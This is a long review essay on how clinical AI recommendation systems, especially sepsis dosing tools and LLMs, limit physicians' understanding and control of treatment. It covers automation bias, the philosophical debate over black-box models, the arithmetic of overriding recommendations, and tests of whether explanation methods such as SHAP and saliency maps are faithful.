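# How clinical AI systems can limit physicians' ability to understand and influence treatment outcomes

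## What clinical AI systems recommend and what physicians need to understand and control

Clinical AI systems use a patient's data to produce an estimate, a label or advice for a physician to act on. Most are trained on the records of earlier patients, while large language models (LLMs), which answer questions in prose, are trained on text. Some systems only warn that a patient may be deteriorating. Others, called treatment recommendation systems, propose a treatment, a dose, or which patients should receive a treatment. The physician usually makes the final decision, but how much that authority matters depends on how much she can find out about a recommendation and whether she can still change what happens to the patient. Her ability to do both can shrink even when her formal authority stays the same.

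### One dose, from the record to the outcome

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. In septic shock, its most severe form, intravenous fluid alone no longer keeps blood pressure up, and the patient also needs a vasopressor, a drug that raises it. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, put hospital mortality in septic shock above 40%. They describe the traditional treatment as aiming for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving fluid until it stops helping, and starting a vasopressor if the shock persists. Physicians still disagree about the right balance between fluid and vasopressors. The paper uses this problem to examine the AI Clinician, a system from Imperial College London that learned from past records to recommend doses of both every four hours.

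A clinical AI system might recommend more fluid for a patient in shock based on 48 items in his electronic record. Because the record is incomplete, omitting for example the water he loses through skin and breath, the system may recommend more fluid when the physician can see that he already has too much. It may also accept a wildly abnormal blood result that she might dismiss as a sampling error. She can still correct the recommendation at this step, but only if she knows which data the system used.

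How the system was developed is harder for physicians to see. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports that the designers chose avoiding death as the system's goal and trained it on data from 17,083 intensive care patients. The records only partly capture why those patients' physicians chose the doses they did. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a review of systems that learn sequences of treatment decisions, warns that such a system may recommend a rare action where the data support it least. A physician who sees only the recommended dose cannot tell when this has happened.

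The physician also cannot alter the calculation once it is running. Because the model uses only the patient's present state and ignores earlier ones, it may recommend an abrupt vasopressor change that usual practice would avoid.

Habli and colleagues argue that the physician either takes the time to form her own opinion, in which case the system adds little, or accepts its advice blindly. This is a bit too simple, since she can accept a recommended dose close to her own estimate and closely examine one that is far from it. But this only works if she forms an estimate before she sees the advice and has time during a busy shift to examine the doses that differ.

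Nurses give the dose and adjust it minute by minute, and the patient's blood pressure may or may not rise. The physician sees how the patient does on that dose but cannot see how the patient would have done on another. Four hours later, the system uses new readings, which the last dose helped produce, to make its next recommendation.

### Four types of system

Dosing software affects treatment more directly than most clinical AI. A risk score gives only the probability of an event, or an alarm when the probability is high, and leaves the choice of treatment to the physician. The 2025 review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes one such system, TREWS, which warns of sepsis.

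A patient classification goes further by attaching a label, such as likely or unlikely to benefit from a drug. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes experiments in which doctors treated fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or weakly sensitive to a treatment. Such a label implies which patients should get more of the drug, without prescribing it, and gives the physician an expectation before she has seen any response.

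Dose recommendations specify how much of a treatment to give. Besides sepsis, researchers have proposed them for transplant patients, whose immune systems physicians must suppress enough to protect the new organ. The types of recommendation overlap. For sepsis fluids, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* distinguishes software that forecasts how much fluid a patient will need, software that estimates whether the patient will respond to fluid, and software that learns a sequence of dosing decisions. All three inform decisions about fluids, but they leave very different amounts for the physician to work out.

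LLMs give advice in prose on almost any question, usually with reasons. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, anticipates errors such as starting HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal (fungal) infection. Fluent wording may make such an error harder to catch. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

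### Black boxes, and four things to understand

A black box is a model whose users cannot follow how it turns patient data into an output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two senses of the term: a function too complicated for any human to understand, or one that its owner keeps secret. Publishing the model would let users follow a secret formula of five terms, but not a neural network with millions of parameters.

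Researchers disagree about how much of this complexity is necessary. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* treats it as inherent to machine learning, unlike trade secrets, which regulation can address. Rudin argues that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful variables. In her example from criminal justice, COMPAS, a proprietary score that uses more than 130 factors, predicts reoffending no better than a three-rule model based on age and past crimes. Researchers would have to test whether the same is true for each clinical problem. In transplant medicine, they have mostly chosen complex models. Clement and Maldonado (2021), in *Augmenting the Transplant Team With Artificial Intelligence*, counted 54 studies that built models, of which 24 used random forests (large collections of decision trees) and 18 used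 neural networks, compared with 9 that used logistic regression.

Developers often add an explanation, that is, information shown with a recommendation that is meant to say why the model gave it. Even a perfect one would answer only part of what a physician may want to know. Rudin points out that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, as opposed to how the world works. For the patient in shock there are four separate things to understand:

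- why the model gave this output, for instance which of the 48 values pushed the fluid dose up;
- when the model is reliable, and whether this patient is of a kind on which it tends to fail;
- whether the treatment works, meaning whether more fluid helps patients like him;
- what would have happened to him without it.

Physicians can know how well a model performs without understanding how it works, and vice versa. When independent researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used risk score, they found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. The score missed two in three septic patients, and roughly seven in eight of its alarms were false. A physician who knows those figures can judge how much weight an alarm deserves without knowing how the model works. She could also read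 every line of a transparent score and not know whether it is accurate in her own hospital.

Clinical research has to establish whether a treatment works, and physicians often lacked that answer long before AI. It is even harder to know whether the treatment helped a particular patient. A drug that helps on average may have done nothing for a patient who was going to recover anyway, and the physician can't observe how the same patient would have done without it.

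Clement and Maldonado note that AI can improve outcomes only where it changes a decision. A system can therefore help only when the physician would have chosen differently without it, and in those cases her own judgement gives her the least reason to follow the advice.

### The right to decide and effective control

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their theory, real authority depends on who holds the information, and a superior who is overloaded or in a hurry tends to lose it to subordinates while keeping formal authority. The distinction fits the physician's position, but only with respect to information and time, because the theory is about people in firms and software has no interests of its own to pursue.

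The physician who signs the order for fluid has formal authority. Effective control, which is what matters for patients, is the ability to change what happens to the patient for good reasons. It requires some grounds for telling a good recommendation from a bad one, time to use them, and a realistic alternative. A physician who refused every third dose at random would make full use of her formal authority but have no effective control. One who checks each dose and accepts them all still has effective control. The number of overrides (decisions to depart from a recommendation) is therefore a poor measure of control unless one also knows why the physicians departed and whether they were right.

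A system can also increase a physician's control. Developers of sepsis warning models have reported detecting the condition 4 to 12 hours before clinicians recognise it. When such a warning is correct, the physician can act earlier, while treatment can still change more of the outcome.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

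*Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a false reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured how often prescribers miss a dangerous order with correct alerts, wrong alerts or none. In the study, 120 senior medical students prescribed in nine simulated scenarios, each with one dangerous order among the drugs requested. They missed that order in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with wrong alerts, which left the dangerous order unmarked and flagged a safe drug. The researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally incorrect and had given them a drug reference to check against. Some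 of the increase over having no alerts may come from the false warning drawing attention elsewhere, since the design always paired a missing alert with a false one. The study was also limited to students, simple alerts and scenarios that all contained an error. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical decision support, describes the habit behind such misses as treating a missing alert or a low risk score as active reassurance.

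### How many physicians use AI, and for what

The American Medical Association (AMA), a national association of US physicians, surveyed 1,692 physicians about AI in January and February 2026. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that 72% of the 1,342 who answered the question on use had taken up at least one listed application, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The most widely quoted figure is 81%, which the AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives as the share who use AI in their practices. The survey report labels that 81% "any awareness or use", and it includes another 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered, so 72% is the better figure for use. The answers are self-reported, and the AMA changed its list of applications and its rules for incomplete answers between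 editions, so the trend is approximate.

Most of this use has little to do with choosing a treatment:

| Application | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
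| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

None of these categories covers choosing a drug or a dose. None of the fifteen applications in the previous edition (AMA, 2025) did either; the closest was a broad item on predicting health risks, quality gaps and treatment outcomes. The share of physicians whose treatment decisions AI now influences is therefore unknown, and it could be larger than the list suggests. For example, a physician who reads an AI summary of the standard of care for sepsis and prescribes accordingly has taken treatment advice, but the survey would count this as using research summaries. The survey also groups care plans and discharge paperwork in one category.

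### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | Which duties to understand follow from which premises | How physicians behave |
| Technical tests of explanations | Whether an explanation matches what determined the output | Whether it helps anyone decide |
| Controlled experiments | That advice caused a change in decisions | The size of the effect in ordinary work |
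| Observation of systems in use | What physicians do with real recommendations, and how patients fare | The cause, where no fair comparison group exists |
| Surveys and interviews | What physicians believe and report | Whether their conduct matches |
| Legal records | Whom the law holds responsible | Harm that never reaches a court |

Most of the controlled experiments are vignette experiments, in which physicians decide on written or simulated cases while researchers vary the advice they see. This isolates the effect of the advice, but physicians can't watch a real patient over time and learn what a treatment does, a limitation Nagendran and colleagues note in their own study.

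Much of the technical literature on treatment systems relies on weaker evidence. Researchers use past records to estimate how patients would have fared under the system's advice. Zhao argues that a good score on such an estimate is not evidence of better care. When physicians accept some recommendations and modify or ignore others, the care patients receive depends on both the physician and the AI, and scoring the software alone does not evaluate their combined decisions.

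Many of the experiments concern diagnosis because researchers can check whether a physician's answer was right. A biopsy, for example, can settle whether a scan showed cancer, so researchers can count how often bad advice misled physicians. Nagendran and colleagues observe that no such gold standard exists for managing fluids and blood pressure in sepsis. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study of sepsis decisions, notes that some treatment strategies lead to fewer deaths than others, but the person deciding may not be able to tell which at the time. Researchers studying treatment therefore often have to measure something else, such as how far a dose moved towards the advice or whether experts agreed with the advice. Clement and Maldonado caution that expert agreement does not make the AI right. Diagnostic studies are thus good evidence that physicians defer to wrong advice, but much weaker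 evidence of how often they would do so when choosing a dose, where a mistake may never be discovered.

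## Arguments about whether physicians must understand the recommendations they follow

If a physician may never find out whether a dose was right, she needs another reason to follow the AI system's recommendation. She might understand why the system recommends the dose, or she might know only that its recommendations usually turn out well. Philosophers disagree about whether a good track record is enough to justify following a recommendation.

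### London's argument from aspirin and lithium

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions* (2019) that physicians can be justified in following recommendations they don't understand. Physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and researchers still cannot explain why it works. Few people think physicians should have withheld either drug until someone found the mechanism.

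London also distrusts explanations. According to the summary in Funer's *The Deception of Certainty* (2022), he points out that medicine has adopted treatments because of causal theories that later turned out to be wrong. He therefore trusts rigorous testing more than the theories offered to explain its results. For AI, this means testing models' accuracy before trying to make them interpretable, so that people can follow how they reach an output.

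Part of the argument depends on the assumption that interpretable models tend to be less accurate. If they are, choosing one leaves some patients in worse health. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes London's verdict that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice", though he makes an exception where there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy. As some support for his view of what patients want, the paper cites two citizens' juries, whose members were less inclined to prioritize interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

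### Chan's reply

*Black-box assisted medical decisions* (Chan, 2023) replies to London by contrasting lithium with black-box recommendations. A physician who prescribes lithium doesn't know how the drug works, but she knows why she is prescribing it. She knows that her patient has unstable moods, and she can look up who took part in the lithium trials and how many improved. A black box may give her a probability that a treatment will succeed, but she cannot tell which facts about the patient weighed heavily in the recommendation.

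A defender of black boxes can answer that the physician may look up the trials of whatever drug the system recommends. Chan accepts this. He calls it "co-pilot" use and compares it to using a spellchecker, since a writer may overlook a mistake but recognise it once the software marks it. He objects to the remaining cases, in which the system finds a pattern across large datasets and recommends a drug whose trials were for a different illness. If the two illnesses are similar enough for the physician to judge that the drug would probably work, this is still co-pilot use. Otherwise, the trials give her no reason to prescribe it.

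This reply succeeds against untested recommendations but is much weaker against a system that has been tested as a whole. Suppose researchers randomly assigned patients to treatment guided by the system or to usual care, and more patients recovered with the system. The physician would know who took part and how many improved, which is most of what Chan says she knows about lithium. She still would not know which facts weighed heavily in the model, but that seems no worse than not knowing how lithium works. Chan's problem case lacks evidence about the treatment, which a trial can supply without anyone understanding the model.

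But such a trial would not support every recommendation equally. In a lithium trial, every patient in one group gets the same drug, whereas a trial of a treatment recommendation system tests many different recommendations together, and a good average result can hide a few harmful ones. The rare actions that Zhao warns about would barely affect the result. The trial would therefore give a physician good reason to follow the system's usual advice but little reason to follow its most surprising advice, the kind Chan worries about.

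Chan also argues that physicians owe their patients reasons for a recommendation, because patients need them to choose between treatments. He cites evidence that patients whose questions are answered are more likely to keep to their treatment. This seems right, but a physician can explain a lot without access to the model. She can say what the drug does, how often it works and what side effects it has, though not why the system ranked it above the alternatives. Chan accepts that she could describe the drawbacks of each option, but thinks an informed choice would still be difficult without the system's rationale. He makes an exception for patients who are so ill that they have little to lose, provided they consent.

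### Funer on the physician's authority

Funer objects to London's view on the grounds that physicians add their own judgment to the statistics. A trial describes a group, and any patient may be an exception to it, so someone has to judge whether the finding applies to that patient. The physician uses the rest of what she knows to do this. Funer grants that her reasoning can look opaque from outside, but she can justify her conclusion when the patient asks. He calls her an epistemic authority, meaning someone whose word a layperson has good reason to accept on her subject. If she passes on an output that she cannot interpret, her expertise adds nothing to it, and in his view she loses her authority on that point.

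One difficulty is that people are often mistaken about their real motives and make up reasons afterwards, as John Zerilli and co-authors observe in a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote. The physician may be doing this when she answers, but her answers can still be useful. If she says that more fluid is right because the patient's blood pressure rose after the last litre, a colleague can check the chart and dispute the inference, whether or not it was her real reason.

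Funer also argues that London neglects values. Decisions about life support, or about a treatment that severely restricts a patient's life, depend on what the patient cares about as well as on what is likely to work. Developers build value judgments into their systems. The designers of the AI Clinician, for example, made avoiding death its goal, but a patient might prefer a shorter life with less suffering.

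Clinical AI can seriously limit physicians' influence over treatment, but making its calculations understandable would not solve this problem. Developers can state a system's goal even if nobody can follow its calculations, and an interpretable system can still be optimized for a goal that the patient would reject. The physician needs to know the goal and be free to recommend something else.

Funer suggests that the need for interpretability grows with the moral weight of the decision. On his view, physicians could use opaque advice on narrowly medical questions much as they use guidelines, but they would need more insight into how the system reached its output when deciding about resuscitation. Many treatments are harder to classify. For example, choosing a fluid dose seems like a narrowly medical question, but less so when the patient is dying and his family wonders whether to continue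 treatment.

### Trusting a method for its track record

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma share London's view about what justifies belief, but are more careful about what justifies action. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), they defend computational reliabilism, the view that a person may justifiably believe a computer's result if the process behind it reliably gives correct results, even if no human can follow that process. Evidence of reliability includes validation tests and the method's past successes and failures. Durán and Jongsma add that even when a result is trustworthy, the physician must still deliberate about what to do.

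A system's track record applies only to particular tasks and patients. The independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model showed that widespread use is no substitute for such a record. A track record is harder to establish for treatment, because nobody can count a system's successes without knowing which doses were right. Reliabilism therefore gives physicians more reason to trust a system that reads scans than one that chooses doses, whose record has to come from comparing similar groups of patients.

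### Why a less accurate model might help patients more

Hatherley and colleagues' main objection to London is that patients' outcomes depend on what physicians do with a model's output as well as on its accuracy, so even a model with an excellent record may do patients little good if physicians ignore its advice. People sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, which is known as algorithm aversion. According to Hatherley and colleagues, it is most common among experts, people who have seen the system make a mistake, and people who find it opaque.

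A hypothetical example shows how this could reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a physician would be right in 75% of cases on her own. A black box is right in 90%, but she follows it only half the time, so she is right in 82.5% of cases. An interpretable model is right in 85%, and she follows it nine times in ten, so she is right in 84%. (Both calculations assume she is equally likely to follow correct and incorrect advice.) She makes slightly more correct decisions with the less accurate model, and London's own condition would permit using it.

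However, all of the gain in this example comes from her following the advice more often. Anything else that persuaded her to follow the black box would work better, such as seeing its results on her own hospital's patients. Showing that interpretability has a value of its own would require showing that it helps physicians tell good advice from bad. Hatherley and colleagues make a plausible case that it could, but offer no direct evidence that it does. They also note Rudin's claim that simple models often match the accuracy of complex ones. Where she is right, the interpretable model is the obvious choice because using it sacrifices no accuracy.

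### When the physician and the system disagree

Suppose the system recommends more fluid for the patient in septic shock, but the physician would rather start a vasopressor. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues point out in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine* that she cannot debate the choice with the system as she could with another physician, even when an explanation method makes its output partly interpretable. Funer calls this situation a stalemate. The physician has reasons for her choice and the system has a record of accuracy, but there is no common standard for weighing one against the other.

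This is too pessimistic when the accuracy of both the system and the physician is known. Suppose the system answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90% of cases and the physician in 80%, and their errors are independent. The system is right and she is wrong in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2), while she is right and the system is wrong in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). They therefore disagree in 26% of cases, and the system is right in 69% of those (18/26). If she knows nothing else, she should lean towards the system.

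Usually the physician does know something else. If she can see that the patient is swollen with fluid and the electronic record omits this, the 90% figure no longer applies to him, and she has good reason to overrule the recommendation. If she cannot name anything the system missed, her disagreement carries less weight. If nobody knows how often the physician or the system is right, as with most sepsis doses, the calculation is impossible and Funer's description is close to the truth.

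Chan advises the physician to consult a colleague. If she still disagrees with the system afterwards, he thinks she may follow her own judgement, because she has a duty to advise patients according to it. Following her own judgement is reasonable when she has a specific reason or the system's record is unknown. It is harder to defend when the system is known to do better on such cases and she has only a hunch.

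Chan also suggests telling the patient about the disagreement and letting him decide. Funer objects that this leaves a sick person with a question his physician could not answer. Funer is right when the question is a medical one, such as whether fluid will raise the patient's blood pressure, but when the choice depends on how much risk to accept for a longer life, the patient is the right person to make it.

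The physician can also look for information that would settle the matter. She might repeat a blood test that looks wrong, or ask a colleague for an opinion before mentioning the system's advice, so that the advice does not influence the answer. These steps take time, but they do not require the system to give reasons.

### The case for letting AI act alone

All of these arguments are based on the assumption that physicians should make the final decision. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla challenged that assumption in the medical journal *JAMA*, in an article titled *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They predict that AI working alone will probably do five tasks better than physicians, including physicians who use AI: taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing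 chronic disease. They also predict that it could be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

According to the synopsis in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), Emanuel and his co-authors rely partly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that paired people with AI. Pairing improved results where the people were better than the model and worsened them where the model was better. In one comparison, GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, against 76% for physicians using it. Emanuel and his co-authors also cite algorithm aversion, as Hatherley and colleagues do, but they conclude that it may be better to remove the physician than to build models physicians will accept, as Hatherley and colleagues recommend.

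Critics' main objection is that little of the evidence comes from treating patients. According to the epocrates synopsis, nearly all of it comes from vignettes and simulated tasks. The 92% figure comes from a trial with 50 physicians, and *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) describes its cases as vignettes based on real, de-identified encounters. In another comparison, AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text, prescribed appropriately in 90% of 159 simulated encounters, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. A later study, described in The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, compared AMIE with 21 physicians on 100 cases in which actors played the patients by text chat. AMIE's plans were more accurate, but it only matched the physicians on treatment decisions.

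The *JAMA* paper dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. The synopsis calls this inconsistent, because newer models have also replaced the ones in the paper's own evidence. Newer models may well be better, which would support the paper's forecast, but that would not show how physicians would perform with them. Two of the paper's four authors also have money at stake. One runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

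Evidence on treatment gives less support to the claim that physicians worsen the model's performance. TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* reports a study in which the OpenAI model o1-preview answered five vignettes about what to do next for a patient. It scored 41 percentage points higher than GPT-4 alone and 41.9 points higher than physicians using GPT-4, so GPT-4 scored about the same with and without a physician. With only five vignettes, the study could easily have missed a real difference, but the figures don't show the large loss seen in diagnosis.

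In a reply published by one of their critics, Wachter, in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer the point about simulation by citing a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients online and then recommended treatment. The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations, but their own were worse. This is Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence, since real patients supplied the information. However, the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, and the comparison they describe doesn't measure how the patients fared.

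*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* addresses that gap by citing a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an LLM-based support system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure. A defender of the *JAMA* article could reply that the trial tested clinicians with AI, the arrangement the article criticises. Still, the trial shows that better scores on paper need not mean healthier patients, and nearly all of the article's evidence consists of such scores.

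Wachter agrees with them that physicians sometimes get in the way when they intervene. He disagrees about what else physicians contribute, and thinks patients will keep valuing it. That may be a good reason to keep physicians, but it isn't a reason to let them overrule a recommendation, which is justified only if their overrides do more good than harm.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a share *a* of a system's recommendations is right. Physicians reject a share *h* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones. Each wrong recommendation they reject is a gain, and each right one is a loss. Out of *N* recommendations, the number of right decisions after overriding is

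N × [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h].

This is more than the original *aN* only if (1 − a)h > af, or equivalently, if h/f > a/(1 − a).

Take 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. Physicians who reject 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones correct 60 errors and introduce 45, which raises the number right to 915. Physicians who reject 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones correct 40 errors and introduce 90, which lowers it to 850. The second group is still four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. That would be good enough for a system that is right 75% of the time, but at 90% they need to be more than nine times as likely:

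| Share of recommendations that are right | Overriding helps only if h/f is above |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

The same physicians can therefore improve the results of a mediocre system and worsen those of a good one, which fits the pattern in the 106 experiments.

The calculation generously assumes that physicians make the right decision whenever they reject a wrong recommendation. If the first group did so only 70% of the time, they would correct 42 errors while introducing 45, and patients would be slightly better off without the overrides. The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If following a wrong recommendation did three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the second group's 40 corrections would prevent as much harm as 120 of their introduced errors would cause, and their overrides would do more good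 than harm.

Researchers can measure *a*, *h* and *f* in diagnostic experiments, but for most treatment decisions they cannot.

An overall accuracy of 90% is also an average. The system may be right 99% of the time for ordinary patients and 60% of the time for those whose records omit something important. A physician who can tell these patients apart doesn't need to be nine times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice in the second group. Suppose she overrides the system only when she has seen something it could not have used, and so rejects 20% of the wrong recommendations and 1% of the right ones. Over 1,000 recommendations, she corrects 20 errors and introduces 9, which raises the number of correct decisions from 900 to 911 even though she accepts 971 of the recommendations.

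## Technical tests of whether explanations reveal how a model reached its recommendation

A physician needs to know what a system based its recommendation on if she is to override it only where it has missed something. Developers offer four main kinds of explanation: scores for how much each item of data mattered (feature importance), heat maps laid over images, models simple enough to read directly, and the reasoning that an LLM writes with its answer. An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the output. A physician can judge whether an explanation makes medical sense, but she can't see whether it is faithful. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the model or its input and checking what happens to the explanation and the output.

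### Feature importance

LIME and SHAP are two especially common explanation methods. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complex model for patients similar to the current one. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the contributors.

Suppose a model predicts a sepsis patient's risk of death from his blood pressure and his lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. It predicts 10% with no information, 30% with lactate alone, 20% with blood pressure alone and 60% with both. How much each value adds depends on which one the model receives first, so the Shapley method averages over both orders:

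| Order | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 30 − 10 = 20 points | 60 − 30 = 30 points |
| Blood pressure first | 60 − 20 = 40 points | 20 − 10 = 10 points |
| Average | 30 points | 20 points |

The two credits add up to 50 percentage points, the whole rise from 10% to 60%. With 48 items of data there are more than 10⁶⁰ possible orders, so software has to estimate the averages. It also has to fill in the values it leaves out, usually with data from other patients, and the choice of those patients affects the scores.

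Other reasonable methods would give different numbers for the same patient. Removing only lactate from the full record lowers the risk by 40 points, and removing only blood pressure lowers it by 30. Starting with neither value, adding only lactate raises the risk by 20 points, and adding only blood pressure raises it by 10. The results differ because the two values together add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The removal method counts those 20 points twice, the adding method leaves them out, and the Shapley method splits them evenly. A physician who finds such scores implausible, as some have in experiments, may therefore be objecting to how the points are divided as much as to the model.

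The 20 points measure how far the patient's low blood pressure reading raised the prediction. Neither this number nor the others show whether raising his blood pressure would help him. If a vasopressor raised it, the model would probably predict a lower risk, but his real risk might stay the same, because the low pressure may be mainly a sign of how severe the infection is. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) adds that SHAP and LIME show which features influenced a prediction but not what the model has learned about them.

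### Readable models and the asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a 1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of rules that people could read, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. Using the rule to decide who could go home would have been dangerous, because patients with asthma would have missed that treatment.

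The most accurate model in that project was a neural network. The researchers decided against using it on patients because it had presumably learned the same pattern, and they could not find out what else it had learned.

The rule linking asthma to lower risk described exactly how the readable model worked. Someone caught the mistake because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but a similar mistake about an obscure blood marker might have gone unnoticed. Feature importance could also have exposed the problem by showing a negative score for asthma, but only if someone had examined the scores of patients with asthma, whereas a reviewer can see the rule in a readable model before it is used on any patient.

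Readable models also let physicians work out in advance how new information would change a recommendation. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes a hypothetical clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. In a linear model, each factor adds a fixed amount to a score, so staff can calculate the effect of a raised troponin level, a sign of heart damage. An LLM given the same result may change its advice and its reasons, but staff have no fixed rule for checking the change.

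London and Rudin disagree about whether this reduces accuracy, and the pneumonia research gives some support to each. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the 1990s, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, the simpler model, scored 0.77. Choosing the simpler model could therefore mean sending home more patients who then die. But in 2015, Caruana and colleagues built a model that adds up a readable curve for each factor and accounts for how some pairs of factors interact. It also scored about 0.86, while a random forest scored 0.85 and logistic regression 0.84.

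Rudin's position therefore seems right for some problems with structured data. It is much weaker for free text and for scans, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. Even with structured data, a physician on a busy shift doesn't have time to read a model with 48 curves and many interactions.

The asthma rule makes predictions more accurate on past records because the patients with asthma in those records did die less often. Deleting the rule would lower the model's score but make the model safer to use. A small loss of accuracy on past records is therefore weak evidence that patients would be worse off.

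### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most. The simplest kind shows the gradient ∂S/∂x, which is how much the model's score *S* would change if a pixel *x* changed slightly. Grad-CAM does something similar for coarser features in a late layer of the network. Maps for newer models often show attention, the weights the model uses to combine different parts of its input.

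In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested heat maps by replacing a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and producing the maps again. The scrambled model could no longer recognise anything, so a map that depends on the model should have changed. Maps made from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same. These unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any trained model.

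Later work narrowed this finding. Some methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the outline of the object remains visible even when the model is useless. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out this multiplication and found that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified responded to scrambling. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) had already proposed a modified method that responds much more strongly. Passing is only a minimum requirement, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes, because a map can change when the model does and still highlight the wrong area.

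*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays against four criteria, and every method failed at least one. Five failed the scrambling test on images of collapsed lungs, and two failed it on images of pneumonia. Guided Backpropagation passed this test after failing it in the 2018 study, but the two studies judged change differently. XRAI was the best at locating abnormalities but failed the scrambling test on both sets. On the pneumonia images, a fixed map of where pneumonia usually appears was better at locating it than seven of the eight methods.

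Checking whether a map locates the disease tests its usefulness, but a map that faithfully shows what the model relied on may fail this test. If a model relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful map should highlight that label. More recent tests therefore hide parts of the image and measure how the model's output changes.

The results of even these tests depend on how researchers hide parts of the image. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied seven heat-map methods to a model that classifies breast MRI scans. They hid the most highlighted regions first and measured how fast the model's confidence fell, with lower scores meaning a faster fall. When they painted the regions black, the best method scored 0.346 and a random order scored 0.355, so the maps looked little better than chance. When they instead removed the regions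 from the model's calculation, the best methods scored 0.336 and a random order scored 0.512. Two methods with nearly equal scores also produced noticeably different maps of scans without a lesion, so a physician's impression of such a scan could depend on which method her hospital used. The model classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly, and the methods may rank differently on a more accurate model.

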